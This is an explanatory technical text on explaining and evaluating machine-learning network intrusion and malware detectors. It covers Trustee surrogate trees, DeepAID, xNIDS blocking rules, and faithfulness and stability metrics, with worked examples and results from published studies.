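A list of feature scores explains one verdict, but a manager who approves a control is approving every verdict it will give. Reading a sample of explanations helps, but it can miss rare faults. If 1% of a filter's blocks rest on an irrelevant feature, an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen explanations has a 37% chance of missing all of those blocks (0.99¹⁰⁰). Explanations also tend to accompany alerts, so they don't cover the traffic that the detector let through, including the attacks it missed. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, warn that methods such as LIME, SHAP and LEMNA can mislead an auditor about the whole model, depending on which verdicts the auditor examines.

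Their alternative is Trustee, a program that imitates the whole detector with a decision tree. Unlike LIME's local surrogate, the tree has to match the detector across a whole dataset. Each path through the tree is a rule. For example, one rule labels a flow as Heartbleed (an attack that makes a server send back the contents of its memory) if the largest packet in the server's response exceeds about 12,000 bytes. The detector stays in service, and the tree only explains it. Replacing the detector with the tree is a separate decision, because it would change detection performance.

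### How Trustee builds a tree

Trustee needs a dataset and the detector's answers, so black-box access is enough. Jacobs and colleagues recommend using the detector's own training data, though other data will do. With the settings they suggest as a starting point, the procedure is:

1. Submit every record in the dataset to the detector and write down its verdict. The true labels play no part from here on.
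2. Draw a random 30% of the records, and train a decision tree on part of the draw to reproduce the detector's verdicts.
3. Test the tree on the rest of the draw. Wherever the tree and the detector disagree, add another copy of the record to the dataset, with the detector's verdict attached. Later draws then contain more of the cases that the trees get wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 fifty times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
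5. Cut this tree down to the k branches that classify the most records, with k = 10 to begin with.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 ten times. Compare the ten pruned trees on the same inputs and output the one that agrees most often, on average, with the other nine.

Trustee therefore trains 500 trees to produce one. The extra copies in step 3 help mainly with complicated detectors. In the Heartbleed experiment, they made the tree about 20% smaller and raised its fidelity by 2 to 3%, but they were unnecessary where the tree was already small.

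Step 6 protects against getting an unrepresentative tree by chance. Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times on the Heartbleed detector without this step. Most of the trees agreed closely, but in a few runs the mean agreement was only about 80%, and an auditor who ran the program once could have received one of those trees. Trustee's documentation also describes a filter that discards trees with a mean agreement below 0.9 by default. Agreement between trees only checks stability, since the trees can all misrepresent the detector in the same way.

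Older pruning methods also exist for step 5. Limiting the tree's depth did worst in the comparison by Jacobs and colleagues. Cost-complexity pruning, a standard method, did about as well as keeping the top k branches. However, its setting controls the tree's size only indirectly, whereas k lets the auditor decide directly how many rules to read.

Trustee then produces a trust report. It shows the pruned tree, the number of records that follow each branch, and the range of values that each important feature takes in the data. The report can also cover repeated rounds in which the program removes the most important feature, retrains the detector and extracts a new tree. A customer with only black-box access can't run these rounds because they can't retrain the detector. Someone who knows the network still has to judge whether the rules make sense. Jacobs and colleagues used such reports to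 expose flaws in several published detectors.

An auditor who receives a trust report should ask for the settings behind it. The sample script in Trustee's *TrustReport for Classification* uses 10 rounds and 5 repeats instead of 50 rounds and 10 repeats. Those settings are fine for the example's small flower dataset, but someone could easily copy them into a firewall audit.

### Fidelity and tree size

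For a detector that outputs classes, Jacobs and colleagues measure fidelity with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here the detector's verdicts serve as the ground truth. P is the fraction of the tree's "attack" verdicts that the detector agrees with, and R is the fraction of the detector's "attack" verdicts that the tree reproduces. For a detector that outputs a number, the measure is R², the fraction of the variation in the detector's scores that the tree accounts for.

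Researchers applied Trustee to seven published models, six of which classify or inspect network traffic, while the seventh adjusts the quality of streamed video. Fidelity was 1.00 for a model that recognises VPN traffic and 0.99 for the other six. Some of these high scores belong to trees too large to read. The detector in the Heartbleed experiment is a random forest that classifies traffic as benign or as one of 13 kinds of attack, and its tree had 899 nodes before pruning.

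Pruning the tree for Kitsune, an anomaly detector for network traffic, to three branches made it readable but reduced its fidelity from 0.99 to 0.94. The pruned tree checks how many packets a device has sent in roughly the last minute and the last second and a half, then outputs one of three anomaly scores: 0.018, 5.338 or 12.49. This is enough to separate quiet traffic from a flood. But Kitsune gave harmless traffic scores as high as about 6.9, so an alert threshold would probably lie near there, and a tree with three possible outputs cannot explain why one packet scored 6.8 and another 7.0.

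The loss can be far greater with more classes. Jacobs and colleagues balanced the random forest's data so that each of the 14 classes made up about 7%. The three largest branches then cover one class each: Heartbleed, password guessing on file-transfer servers, and password guessing on remote-login servers. The other 79% of the records fall into branches that the published diagram replaces with dots. If the pruned tree gave a single answer for all of them, it could match the forest on at most four of the 14 classes, or 29% of the records. The Heartbleed branch would still accurately describe how the forest treats Heartbleed in this dataset. Jacobs and colleagues note more generally that a tree with poor overall fidelity can be informative about one class, which is a good reason to report fidelity for each branch.

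Readers can easily mistake the full tree's fidelity for that of the smaller, pruned tree. The slides for a later talk, *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2023), show 0.99 beside Kitsune's five-node tree, although the paper gives 0.94 for it. The sample code for the Trustee software returns both a full and a pruned tree but calculates its fidelity report on the full one. An auditor who intends to rely on the pruned tree has to measure its fidelity separately.

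Even a perfect fidelity score only covers the data used to measure it. The tree for the VPN model has seven nodes and reproduces all of the model's verdicts on the test data using just three bytes of each recording. Jacobs and colleagues then altered those three bytes in the VPN samples so that a model following the tree's rules would misclassify every one, but the model's F1 score against the true labels stayed at 0.955. Other bytes, which the tree had not needed, carried the same information, and the model could use them. A surrogate with perfect fidelity therefore identifies features that are sufficient to predict the model's verdicts on a dataset, but an experiment like this one is needed to find out whether the model depends on them.

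### The trap in the agreement figure

Many fidelity figures are the percentage of inputs on which the surrogate and the detector agree. Suppose a detector inspects 100,000 flows and flags 100. A "tree" that always answers "benign" agrees with it on the other 99,900, so it has 99.9% fidelity without explaining anything about the detector.

Suppose another tree reproduces 95 of the 100 flags but also flags 200 flows that the detector lets through. It agrees with the detector on 99,795 flows, which is fewer than the first tree, even though only the second tree describes what the detector blocks.

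| Tree | Overall agreement | Agreement on flagged flows | Agreement on unflagged flows | Tree's flags that the detector shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "benign" | 99.9% | 0% | 100% | none to share |
| Tree with rules for attacks | 99.8% | 95% | 99.8% | 32% |

The reason is visible in the formula. If the detector flags a share q of all flows,

overall agreement = q × (agreement on flagged flows) + (1 − q) × (agreement on unflagged flows)

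With q = 0.001, going from no agreement to full agreement on the flagged flows raises overall agreement by only 0.1 percentage points. But those are the flows the control acts on, so an auditor needs the two agreement rates separately. The last column of the table is also useful because the detector shares only 95 of the second tree's 295 flags, so someone who reads that tree's rules would think the detector blocks about three times as much as it does.

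F1 avoids this problem only if it is reported for the flagged class, where the always-benign tree scores 0 and the other tree scores 0.48. Software often averages F1 over the classes. When that average is weighted by class size, the always-benign tree scores 0.9985, which would look excellent in a table. The sample code for Trustee prints agreement with the detector for each class, so readers can check the flagged class separately.

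Rare flags also cause problems when the algorithm samples and prunes. If the detector flags only five flows of a rare attack, a random 30% sample will miss all five about one time in six (0.7⁵ = 0.17). Pruning is worse, because it keeps the branches that classify the most records. When 99.9% of the records are benign, the ten largest branches may all lead to "benign", leaving the auditor with a tree that contains no reasons for blocking.

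Jacobs and colleagues therefore assume balanced data and say that users should balance their datasets first. Balancing solves the pruning problem but creates two others. First, it can hide false alarms. On a dataset with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged flows, the second tree in the table would have an agreement of 97.4%, even though two-thirds of its flags would be wrong on live traffic. Second, balancing by copying rare records adds no new evidence. In the Heartbleed experiment, the quarter of the data used for testing contained only three Heartbleed flows, which suggests that the rest contained about nine. After balancing, copies of those few flows made up 7% of the data. An auditor should build the tree on balanced data, measure its agreement again at the real proportions, and count the distinct flagged records that support each branch.

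### Anomaly detectors and the nearest normal input

The random forest learned from labelled attacks, so its tree can end in branches named after them. Many anomaly detectors train only on normal data, so they have no attack class to explain a verdict with. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue in *DeepAID* that an explanation for such a detector should show why it did not classify an input as normal, rather than why it classified the input as an attack.

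Kitsune contains autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. After training on normal traffic, they reconstruct normal traffic accurately and unfamiliar traffic badly, so the reconstruction error is used as the anomaly score. DeepLog, a detector for system logs, predicts the next entry from the previous ones and raises an alert if the actual entry was very unlikely.

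Ordinary attribution methods can be applied to an anomaly score. In *XNIDS*, Wei, Li and colleagues did this with LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, Integrated Gradients and LRP, and Trustee similarly extracted a tree from Kitsune. The difficulty is again the baseline, because an all-zero flow may itself be highly abnormal. LIME sets random features to zero, which can likewise produce copies that are all abnormal in different ways. A surrogate fitted to those copies describes differences between kinds of abnormal traffic.

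DeepAID looks for a normal input close to the alert and reports the difference between the two. For an alert x° in a table of features, it seeks the reference x* that minimises

‖x* − x°‖₂ + λ‖x* − x°‖₀

subject to two conditions: the detector's error on x* must be below its alert threshold, and every feature must stay within its permitted range. The first term is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two inputs. The second counts the features that differ, and λ sets how much each additional feature costs.

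For example, suppose a detector has learned that office computers send about half as much data as they receive. Both amounts are scaled between 0 and 1, the error is the gap between the amount sent and half the amount received, and the threshold is 0.1. One computer has sent 0.9 and received 0.4, so the error is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The closest normal input has about 0.42 sent and 0.64 received, a distance of 0.54. Changing only the amount sent means reducing it to about 0.3, a distance of 0.6. This is further away but changes only one feature, so DeepAID selects it if λ is above roughly 0.06. The explanation is that the computer sent 0.9, when a normal one receiving the same amount would have sent at most 0.3. Changing only the amount received would not work, because it would have to reach 1.6, above the maximum of 1.

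With a hundred features, finding the exact minimum is impractical. DeepAID starts at the alert with a little random noise added and follows gradients until the error falls just below the threshold. It then keeps only the change to the most influential feature, resets the others to their original values and repeats. Because it uses gradients, the method needs white-box access, and it may find a reference that is not the closest one. Log entries can't change gradually, so for DeepLog, DeepAID first tests whether the last entry or the earlier ones caused the alert, then replaces entries until the sequence looks normal.

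Han and colleagues tested DeepAID on Kitsune, DeepLog and GLGV, which looks for unusual logins between machines. They report that DeepAID had better fidelity, stability, robustness and speed than earlier methods. They also built an add-on called Distiller, which stores explanations and experts' corrections in a simple model of states and transitions. Distiller works alongside the detector and is partly meant to reduce repeated false alarms.

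Wei and colleagues criticise DeepAID for treating features as independent and for explaining only Kitsune's neural networks, not the step that turns packets into features. Kitsune's features are related because it calculates the same 23 statistics over five time windows, from 100 milliseconds to a minute, for a total of 115 features. A DeepAID reference, the "normal" flow that an analyst compares with an alert, could have a lower packet count for the last minute than for the last 1.5 seconds. Each value would be within its permitted range, but no real traffic could produce both.

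### Earlier traffic in xNIDS

Wei and colleagues designed xNIDS for detectors that judge each packet or flow partly by what came before. Someone who scans a network to identify its machines' operating systems may use several protocols in turn, but the packet that triggers the alert contains only one, so an explanation of that packet alone would leave out most of the scan. In their tests, the current input was enough for a useful explanation in 74% of the anomalous samples for Kitsune, 64% for ODDS (a bot detector) and 70% for two other detectors, RNN-IDS and AE-IDS, while the remaining samples needed earlier traffic.

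xNIDS first works out how much history matters. It gives the detector a certain number of earlier inputs and checks whether the score stays within 0.01 of the original. If not, it doubles the number, and otherwise it halves it, up to ten times. It then tries leaving out whole hosts and protocols to see which of the remaining inputs the detector can do without. Like LIME, it creates altered copies and fits a linear model to the detector's answers, but it draws more of its changes from recent inputs, on the assumption that they usually influence the detector more.

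The linear model also has to cope with related features. LEMNA's constraint on neighbours doesn't suit packet headers, where the features for TCP and UDP may sit side by side although a packet can use only one of them. xNIDS sorts features into groups instead, such as everything that belongs to TCP, and minimises

(1/2n)‖y − g‖² + (1 − α)λ Σ √p_q ‖β_q‖₂ + αλ‖β‖₁

Here y contains the detector's outputs for n altered copies, g contains the linear model's outputs, β_q contains the coefficients for group q, and p_q is the number of features in that group. The first term measures how closely the linear model matches the detector. The second tends to push whole groups of coefficients to zero together, and the third pushes individual coefficients to zero. Wei and colleagues set α to 0.05, so most of the penalty applies to groups, and the explanation may drop every UDP feature while keeping two or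 three TCP features.

The fidelity test altered the features each method ranked highest and measured how quickly the detector's accuracy fell. A smaller area under the resulting curve means the method found features that mattered more. Stability is the share of top features that stayed the same over repeated runs.

| Detector | Fidelity test, xNIDS (lower is better) | Fidelity test, LRP | Stability, xNIDS (higher is better) | Stability, best of LIME, SHAP and LEMNA |
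|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.316 | 0.409 | 0.850 | 0.563 |
| ODDS | 0.325 | 0.427 | 0.830 | 0.640 |
| RNN-IDS | 0.430 | 0.507 | 0.914 | 0.482 |
| AE-IDS | 0.331 | 0.438 | 0.807 | 0.543 |

LRP came closest to xNIDS on fidelity for all four detectors. LRP and Integrated Gradients are more stable than xNIDS because they always give the same scores for the same input. The comparison favoured xNIDS by using the detectors' own grouping of features, which a customer may not have. If neither the grouping nor suitable data is available, xNIDS has to put each feature in its own group and loses much of what distinguishes it from LIME.

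Over 90% of the explanations took less than 600 milliseconds. At that speed, one process could explain at least 6,000 alerts an hour, which is enough if it explains only alerts and not every flow.

### From an explanation to a blocking rule

An analyst who understands an alert still has to stop the attack, and a firewall cannot always act on the features that the explanation marks as important. It can match an address, a port or a protocol, but not "the weighted packet count over the last minute". Such features also make explanations harder for people to use. *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) addresses this problem with a framework called EXP-SEC, which aims to explain alerts in terms that fit what analysts already know about attacks.

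xNIDS generates the blocking rules itself. It first chooses a scope by counting packets in the relevant traffic. If the largest count belongs to a shared protocol or port and not to any one address, several machines are probably involved, and the rule covers multiple hosts. If one address dominates and the important features include several protocols or ports, the rule covers that host. If one address dominates with a single protocol and port, the rule covers only that flow.

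In one example, 12 packets come from the same address, nine of them share a protocol and a port, and the important features are TCP and its SYN flag, which opens a connection. The scope from this analysis is therefore a single flow. The final scope also depends on which of three strategies the operator has chosen. "Passive" always blocks flows, "aggressive" always blocks whole hosts, and "assertive" keeps the scope from the analysis. Here the operator chose "aggressive", so the final rule drops everything from that address for ten minutes. Operators can also list critical services that no rule may block.

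Wei and colleagues measured the share of traffic flows that the rules blocked while active. The passive strategy blocked 74.28% of malicious flows on average and 0.32% of harmless ones. The assertive strategy blocked 95.72% of malicious flows and 1.46% of harmless ones. The aggressive strategy blocked 97.34% of malicious flows, but it blocked many more harmless flows than the assertive strategy because infected machines also do legitimate work.

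They then used the explanations to find out why the detectors raised false alarms. The largest group consisted of 137,583 harmless samples from infected machines. Narrower rules reduced the number blocked from 136,425 to zero, although the detector still misclassified all of them. For harmless traffic of a kind the detector had not seen before, retraining on additional data cut the number blocked from 35,562 to 1,141. For harmless traffic disturbed by the attack, the number fell only from 44,371 to 15,369. After these repairs, the passive and assertive strategies blocked less than 0.04% of harmless traffic. These figures come from detectors already diagnosed and repaired for these attacks, so an organisation installing the system should expect results closer to those from before the repairs.

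Responding to an alert with a rule that is too broad can cause an outage. If the top features are an address, TCP and a port, a rule that blocks all TCP traffic would stop the attack along with nearly all web browsing and email. One of Wei and colleagues' rules against SSDP amplification, an attack that abuses a protocol for discovering devices, blocks port 1900 for everyone, then readmits harmless hosts one at a time. This works only if someone has a complete list of the harmless hosts.

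A rule that is too narrow may block an attack that has already happened but miss a slightly changed version of it. For a flood of web requests, xNIDS ranked the Referer highest, the field that names the page a request supposedly came from. The explanation was correct, since all the bots in the experiment used the same link, but a rule that blocks this Referer would fail as soon as the attacker changed one line of text. The passive strategy has a milder form of the same weakness, because an infected machine can switch to a protocol that the strategy's rule doesn't cover. This helps explain why about a quarter of the malicious traffic got through.

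Better fidelity does not determine how broad a rule should be, because feature scores rank the reasons for one verdict, while a rule needs a boundary that also holds for traffic the detector has not judged yet. If the verdict was a false alarm, a faithful explanation makes matters worse because it identifies exactly which harmless traffic to block. An attacker may also forge the source address of an important server so that the control blocks that server. The list of protected services prevents this only for the servers on it.

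Translating a rule into a particular firewall's language can also change it. Wei and colleagues could carry expiry times and priorities over to OpenFlow, a system for programming network switches, but not to three other common tools, iptables, Pfsense and Squid. In those three, a block meant to last ten minutes may therefore stay in place until somebody notices it.

Before a generated rule takes effect, the operator can check whether it is too broad by replaying a recent day of ordinary traffic through it and counting what it would have blocked. Replaying the attack with a different address, port and Referer, and counting what gets through, shows whether the rule is too narrow. During a fast attack there may be no time for either test. A rule that covers a single flow and has a working expiry time then does the least damage if it is wrong.

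## Measuring how faithfully an explanation describes the model

Replaying traffic through a blocking rule tests the rule, but not whether the explanation behind it accurately describes the detector. Because the detector is opaque, nobody has a correct explanation to compare with, so testers usually check the explanation indirectly. An explanation implies that some changes to the input will affect the verdict more than others. The tester makes those changes, queries the detector again and checks whether the verdict responds as the explanation implies.

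### Removing the top features

Warnecke and colleagues call the basic removal test descriptive accuracy:

DAₖ(x) = f(x with its k most relevant features set to 0)

Here f is the detector's score for its original verdict. If the explanation identifies the features that matter, the score falls quickly as k rises, so a low value is good.

For example, extend the earlier phishing filter with two minor features. C is 1 if the email has urgent wording, and D is 1 if the recipient has never heard from the sender:

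f = 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.5AB + 0.06C + 0.04D

An email with all four features scores 1.0. One explanation ranks the new domain (A) first and the login form (B) second, while another ranks the two minor features highest.

| Features removed | Score, ranking A, B, C, D | Score, ranking C, D, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
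| Area under the curve | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The score is the area under the straight lines joining the points, divided by the number of steps. It has to be compared with other rankings on the same detector, because a score of 0.67 might be good on one detector and bad on another. Here the best possible ranking scores 0.30 and random rankings average 0.45, so the second explanation, at 0.67, is worse than chance.

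The opposite test keeps only the top features and removes the rest. With just A and B, the email scores 0.9, so these two features nearly reproduce the verdict. *PROVEX* (2025) reports both tests for an intrusion detector that reads a graph of system activity. Removing the highlighted part of the graph lowered the detector's probability by 0.82, and keeping only that part lowered it by 0.15.

Guo and colleagues used three related tests for LEMNA, which count verdicts instead of measuring scores:

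- The deduction test removes the top features from the input. Few inputs should keep their original verdict.
- The augmentation test copies the top features into an input from the opposite class. Many of these inputs should switch to the verdict being explained.
- The synthetic test keeps the top features and fills in the others at random. Again, many inputs should get the verdict being explained.

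The tests can give different results for the same explanation. Suppose the filter blocks emails scoring above 0.5 and an explanation lists only the new domain. Removing the domain lowers the score to 0.30, so the explanation passes the deduction test. But copying the domain into an email with none of the four features raises that email's score only to 0.30, so the explanation fails the augmentation test. The new domain is necessary for this block but not sufficient. The ranking of explanation methods can also change between tests for similar reasons. In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026), occlusion did best on the deduction test, while a self-explaining network led the synthetic test on three of five datasets.

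### Testing the scores as numbers

Removal curves use only the order of the features. If the display says that the domain contributed 0.45, the number needs its own test. Faithfulness correlation removes random groups of features and compares two quantities for each group S:

correlation between Σ φᵢ (over i in S) and f(x) − f(x with S set to its baseline)

The left side is the total score the explanation gave the group, and the right side is the drop the detector actually shows. A value of 1 means the two sides rise and fall together.

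Because correlation does not depend on scale, an explanation's values can correlate strongly with the measured drops in score and still differ from them in size. The phishing email's Shapley values are 0.45, 0.35, 0.06 and 0.04, and removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 0.70, 0.60, 0.06 and 0.04. The correlation is 0.997, although the first two Shapley values are well below the measured drops.

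Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyses, does penalise such gaps. It is the average squared error of the predicted drop:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

I is the change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the tester chooses. That choice can determine which method has the lower infidelity. If the tester removes one feature at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of zero, because its scores are exactly the resulting drops in the model's output, and the Shapley values have 0.031. If the tester removes A and B together, the Shapley values correctly predict a drop of 0.8, while occlusion predicts 1.3 and has a squared error of 0.25. Neither method has been miscalculated, so an auditor who receives an infidelity figure needs to know which features the tester changed,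 and how.

### Sparsity, stability, blank explanations and run time

A faithful explanation is of little use if it marks thousands of features. To measure sparsity, Warnecke and colleagues scale the relevance scores to lie between −1 and 1 and compute the mass around zero:

MAZ(r) = share of features whose scaled score lies between −r and r

If this share is high for a small r, most features matter very little, so the analyst has a short list to read. For one malicious Android app, LRP gave 14 features a scaled score above 0.2, whereas LEMNA gave 2,048 features a score that high.

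Stability is the overlap between the top features of two runs on the same input:

overlap = |T₁ ∩ T₂| / k

T₁ and T₂ are the sets of the k highest-ranked features. An overlap of 0.3 with k = 10 means three of the ten features appear in both sets. The same formula can compare two methods. A related measure, max sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation when the input changes slightly.

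Warnecke and colleagues also test for completeness, meaning that a method produces a usable explanation for every possible input. (This is unrelated to the completeness of Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline.) An attacker could exploit inputs that produce blank explanations. Run time matters too, since LEMNA needed about an hour to explain the largest app in their data, which had 530,000 features.

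### Six methods on four detectors

Warnecke and colleagues applied these tests to six explanation methods in the foundational comparison for security. They rebuilt four neural-network detectors: Drebin+, which uses Drebin's features; Mimicus+, which detects malicious PDF files; DAMD, which analyzes the raw instructions of Android apps; and VulDeePecker, which detects vulnerabilities in source code. The table gives averages over the four detectors.

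| Method | Area under the removal curve (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 | 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 | 0.2 |
| Gradient | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

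The time for LRP is the average of its four separate times, not the 0.05 seconds in the paper's summary, which is their sum. The times for LIME, LEMNA and SHAP leave out creating altered copies and querying the detector, so a customer would wait longer than these figures suggest.

Integrated Gradients and LRP have the best average scores, but results vary widely between detectors. Plain gradients did as well as LRP on Drebin+ and Mimicus+ but far worse on DAMD, where they had an area of 0.858 and LRP had 0.504 (lower is better). On VulDeePecker, LIME and Integrated Gradients effectively tied, at 0.571 and 0.574. For a particular detector, the ranking is therefore most useful for deciding which methods to test first.

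The stability averages for LIME and SHAP are also lower than most users would see, because the results on DAMD pull them down. DAMD's inputs can have hundreds of thousands of features, and LIME had only 500 altered copies to learn from, so its overlap there was 0.040. SHAP's was 0.007. On the other three detectors, LIME averages 0.46 and SHAP 0.37, which is still poor, since more than half of the top ten features change from one run to the next. More copies would probably help but would require more queries. The SHAP figures come from the version that samples copies, so they are weak evidence about TreeSHAP, which does not sample.

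Blank explanations were common for benign apps. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA compare altered copies of a sample that keep the original verdict with altered copies that get the opposite one. Warnecke and colleagues found that these methods need at least 5% of the copies to get the opposite verdict, and even this is only sometimes enough. In Drebin+, 97.1% of malicious samples met this condition, but only 31% of benign samples did according to the main text, or 24.2% according to a table in the appendix.

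The asymmetry arises because a few features make an app look malicious. Removing them changes the verdict to "benign", but removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. A demonstration on blocked apps can therefore succeed even if the method returns nothing for most of the apps the detector allowed. Those apps include the missed malware, and an auditor investigating a breach will want to know why the detector allowed it.

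An auditor without access to the detector's parameters can train an imitation network on the detector's outputs and explain the imitation with a white-box method. Warnecke and colleagues tried this with LRP. About 70% of the top ten features matched those of the original network for Drebin+, and about 55% for Mimicus+. They consider this better than the black-box methods, but three to five of every ten listed features may still belong only to the imitation.

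### Explaining which alerts are important

Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) reached a different ranking in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*. They used alerts that the rule-based detector Suricata had raised at Tallinn University of Technology over 60 days in early 2022. People had labelled groups of alerts "important" or "irrelevant". Kalakoti and colleagues took 10,000 of each and trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to tell them apart. It classified 3,985 of 4,000 test cases correctly.

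They also asked the university's security analysts which features determine whether an alert matters. The analysts chose five: the ID of the Suricata rule that fired, how often that rule fires per day, how similar the alert group is to others in its cluster, how common its rule ID is in that cluster, and whether the clustering program marks the group as an outlier. The researchers then used four explanation methods to explain 2,000 verdicts.

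| Method | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Max sensitivity (lower is better) | Complexity (lower is better) | Analysts' features found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.756 | 0.0008 | 2.26 | 68% |
| LIME | 0.421 | 0.362 | 3.03 | 53% |
| SHAP | 0.396 | 0.025 | 2.47 | 47% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.176 | 0.177 | 2.17 | 34% |

Complexity is the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total absolute score. With natural logarithms, a complexity of 2.17 corresponds to about nine equally important features, and 3.03 to about 21. The last column gives the share of the analysts' five features that appeared at the top of the explanation. On average, 3.4 of the five appeared there with DeepLIFT and 1.7 with Integrated Gradients.

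DeepLIFT scored best on every metric in the table except complexity. Kalakoti and colleagues do not isolate the reason. DeepLIFT might have an advantage because it divides up a difference from a baseline and the faithfulness test replaces features with a baseline, but Integrated Gradients also divides up such a difference and came last. Its correlation also varied greatly between alerts, with a standard deviation of 0.38 around the mean of 0.18, so it must have been negative for many of them. One possible cause is that the network almost always makes predictions with near certainty. Removing features then usually barely changes its output, and noise can easily swamp a correlation between scores and such small changes.

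Two of the measures support the conclusion less than they seem to. An explanation that finds the analysts' features is plausible to analysts, but it may not be faithful to the model. If the network relied on something the analysts would never use, a faithful explanation would score badly. The study also measured the share of the total score that falls on the analysts' features, and DeepLIFT led with an average of 0.78. But the standard deviation was 25.3, probably because positive and negative scores can cancel and leave a divisor near zero. With 2,000 alerts, the average is uncertain by more than 0.5 in either direction, so DeepLIFT's lead over SHAP, which averaged 0.65, isn't evidence that it does better on this measure.

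The faithfulness result is solid for this network, but the ranking differs on other detectors. Bhusal and colleagues found the reverse order, with an average faithfulness correlation of 0.777 for Integrated Gradients and 0.667 for DeepLIFT. In one set of experiments on detectors of vulnerable code, DeepLIFT had the lowest fidelity of five methods.

### Faithful explanations of the wrong lines

Those experiments come from Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, who tested ten explanation methods on seven neural networks that look for vulnerabilities in source code. One dataset, SARD, consists largely of artificial test programs. The other, named Fan after its creator, comes from real open-source projects. For both, Cheng and colleagues knew which lines mattered. They could therefore measure fidelity, as the average drop in the detector's score after masking the top features,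 and also check whether the explanation pointed to the vulnerability:

line coverage = |highlighted code ∩ vulnerable code| / |vulnerable code|

Fidelity depended heavily on the dataset. For the detector SySeVR, masking LIME's top seven tokens (words and symbols of code) lowered the score by 0.86 on SARD but by only 0.22 on the Fan data. LIME works the same way on both, so the difference probably comes from the detector and the code. All the detectors performed much worse on the Fan data, and the evidence in real functions may be spread over more tokens.

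Their random baseline exposed a weakness in one of the tests. For the detectors that read code as a graph, Cheng and colleagues also kept the highlighted statements and masked the rest. On the Fan data, randomly chosen statements scored well on this test because the detectors' scores hardly changed whatever was masked. A high result was therefore not evidence that the explanation was faithful.

An explanation can have high fidelity and still miss the vulnerability. The explanation method GNNExplainer reached 74% to 92% fidelity on the detector IVDetect but covered only 7% to 64% of the lines that trigger the vulnerability. For a simpler detector, TokenLSTM, SHAP's top seven tokens covered 23% of the code that a repair would change, compared with 11% for random tokens and 85% for the best possible choice. In one example from the file-transfer tool curl, programmers fixed the bug by changing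 "len -= cut" to "len -= cut + 1". The detector had correctly flagged the function, but none of five explanation methods highlighted that line.

An explanation that highlights code unrelated to a vulnerability may still be accurate, because some detectors evidently rely on such code. Cheng and colleagues masked one to three random pieces of code at a time and examined the maskings that reversed a detector's verdict. Depending on the detector, 43% to 90% of these maskings touched no line connected with the vulnerability or its repair. The team also repaired vulnerable programs by hand in ways absent from the training data, and the detectors recognised only 10% to 32% of the repaired programs as safe. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for judging explanations of vulnerability detectors, but their results suggest that it did measure how accurately the explanations describe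 the detectors.

Line coverage is still necessary because a programmer needs the right line to fix the bug. But it depends on both the detector and the explanation, so low coverage alone doesn't show which one is wrong. If coverage is low but fidelity is high, the problem is probably in the detector.

### When methods disagree about one verdict

Bhusal and colleagues gave seven attribution methods the same alert from DeepLog, the detector for system logs, for a sequence of ten log events. Three methods, including DeepLIFT, gave the highest rank to the first event, a routine message about receiving a block of data. Others gave that event a negative score. Integrated Gradients, LIME and occlusion chose a message about a process terminating. An expert with over ten years' experience agreed with that choice and thought the first event should not have appeared at all. The expert also wanted a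 confidence level for each ranking, which none of the methods reported.

They also published the top ten features that each of eight methods found for malicious PDF files, so anyone can count the overlaps. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT list the same ten features. Integrated Gradients shares six with SHAP and one each with LIME, occlusion and plain gradients. LIME and occlusion have none in common.

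A majority vote is a poor way to settle this disagreement. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agree here partly because they are closely related, so they should not count as two independent results. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, since the methods measure different things and may use different baselines. The rest is error, but we can't tell how much from the lists alone.

Expert opinion doesn't settle whether an explanation is faithful, either. Occlusion had a faithfulness correlation of 0.676, about the same as DeepLIFT's 0.667, yet Bhusal and colleagues judged its explanations poor and gave it the lowest rating. They regard this as evidence that numerical tests can mislead, but the PDF detector may actually rely on the odd features that occlusion listed, such as the time zone of the creation date.

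### How the tests themselves can fail

A removal test can give the detector inputs unlike any in its training data. An email without a login form is normal, but a PDF file with zero pages or a TCP connection with zero packets is not. If the score falls, the missing feature may have mattered, or the detector may be responding unpredictably to a strange input. The result also depends on the replacement value. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), for example, replaces the top features with average values, so its result reflects that choice as well as the ranking. The problem is worse for anomaly detectors, because an unnatural removal can raise the anomaly score even if the removed feature caused the alert.

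Removal tests also favour methods that resemble them, such as occlusion, which works by removing features. Redundant features can also make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. In the earlier example of two suspicious function calls, the score falls only when both are removed, which is a reason to plot the whole curve rather than rely on a single value of k.

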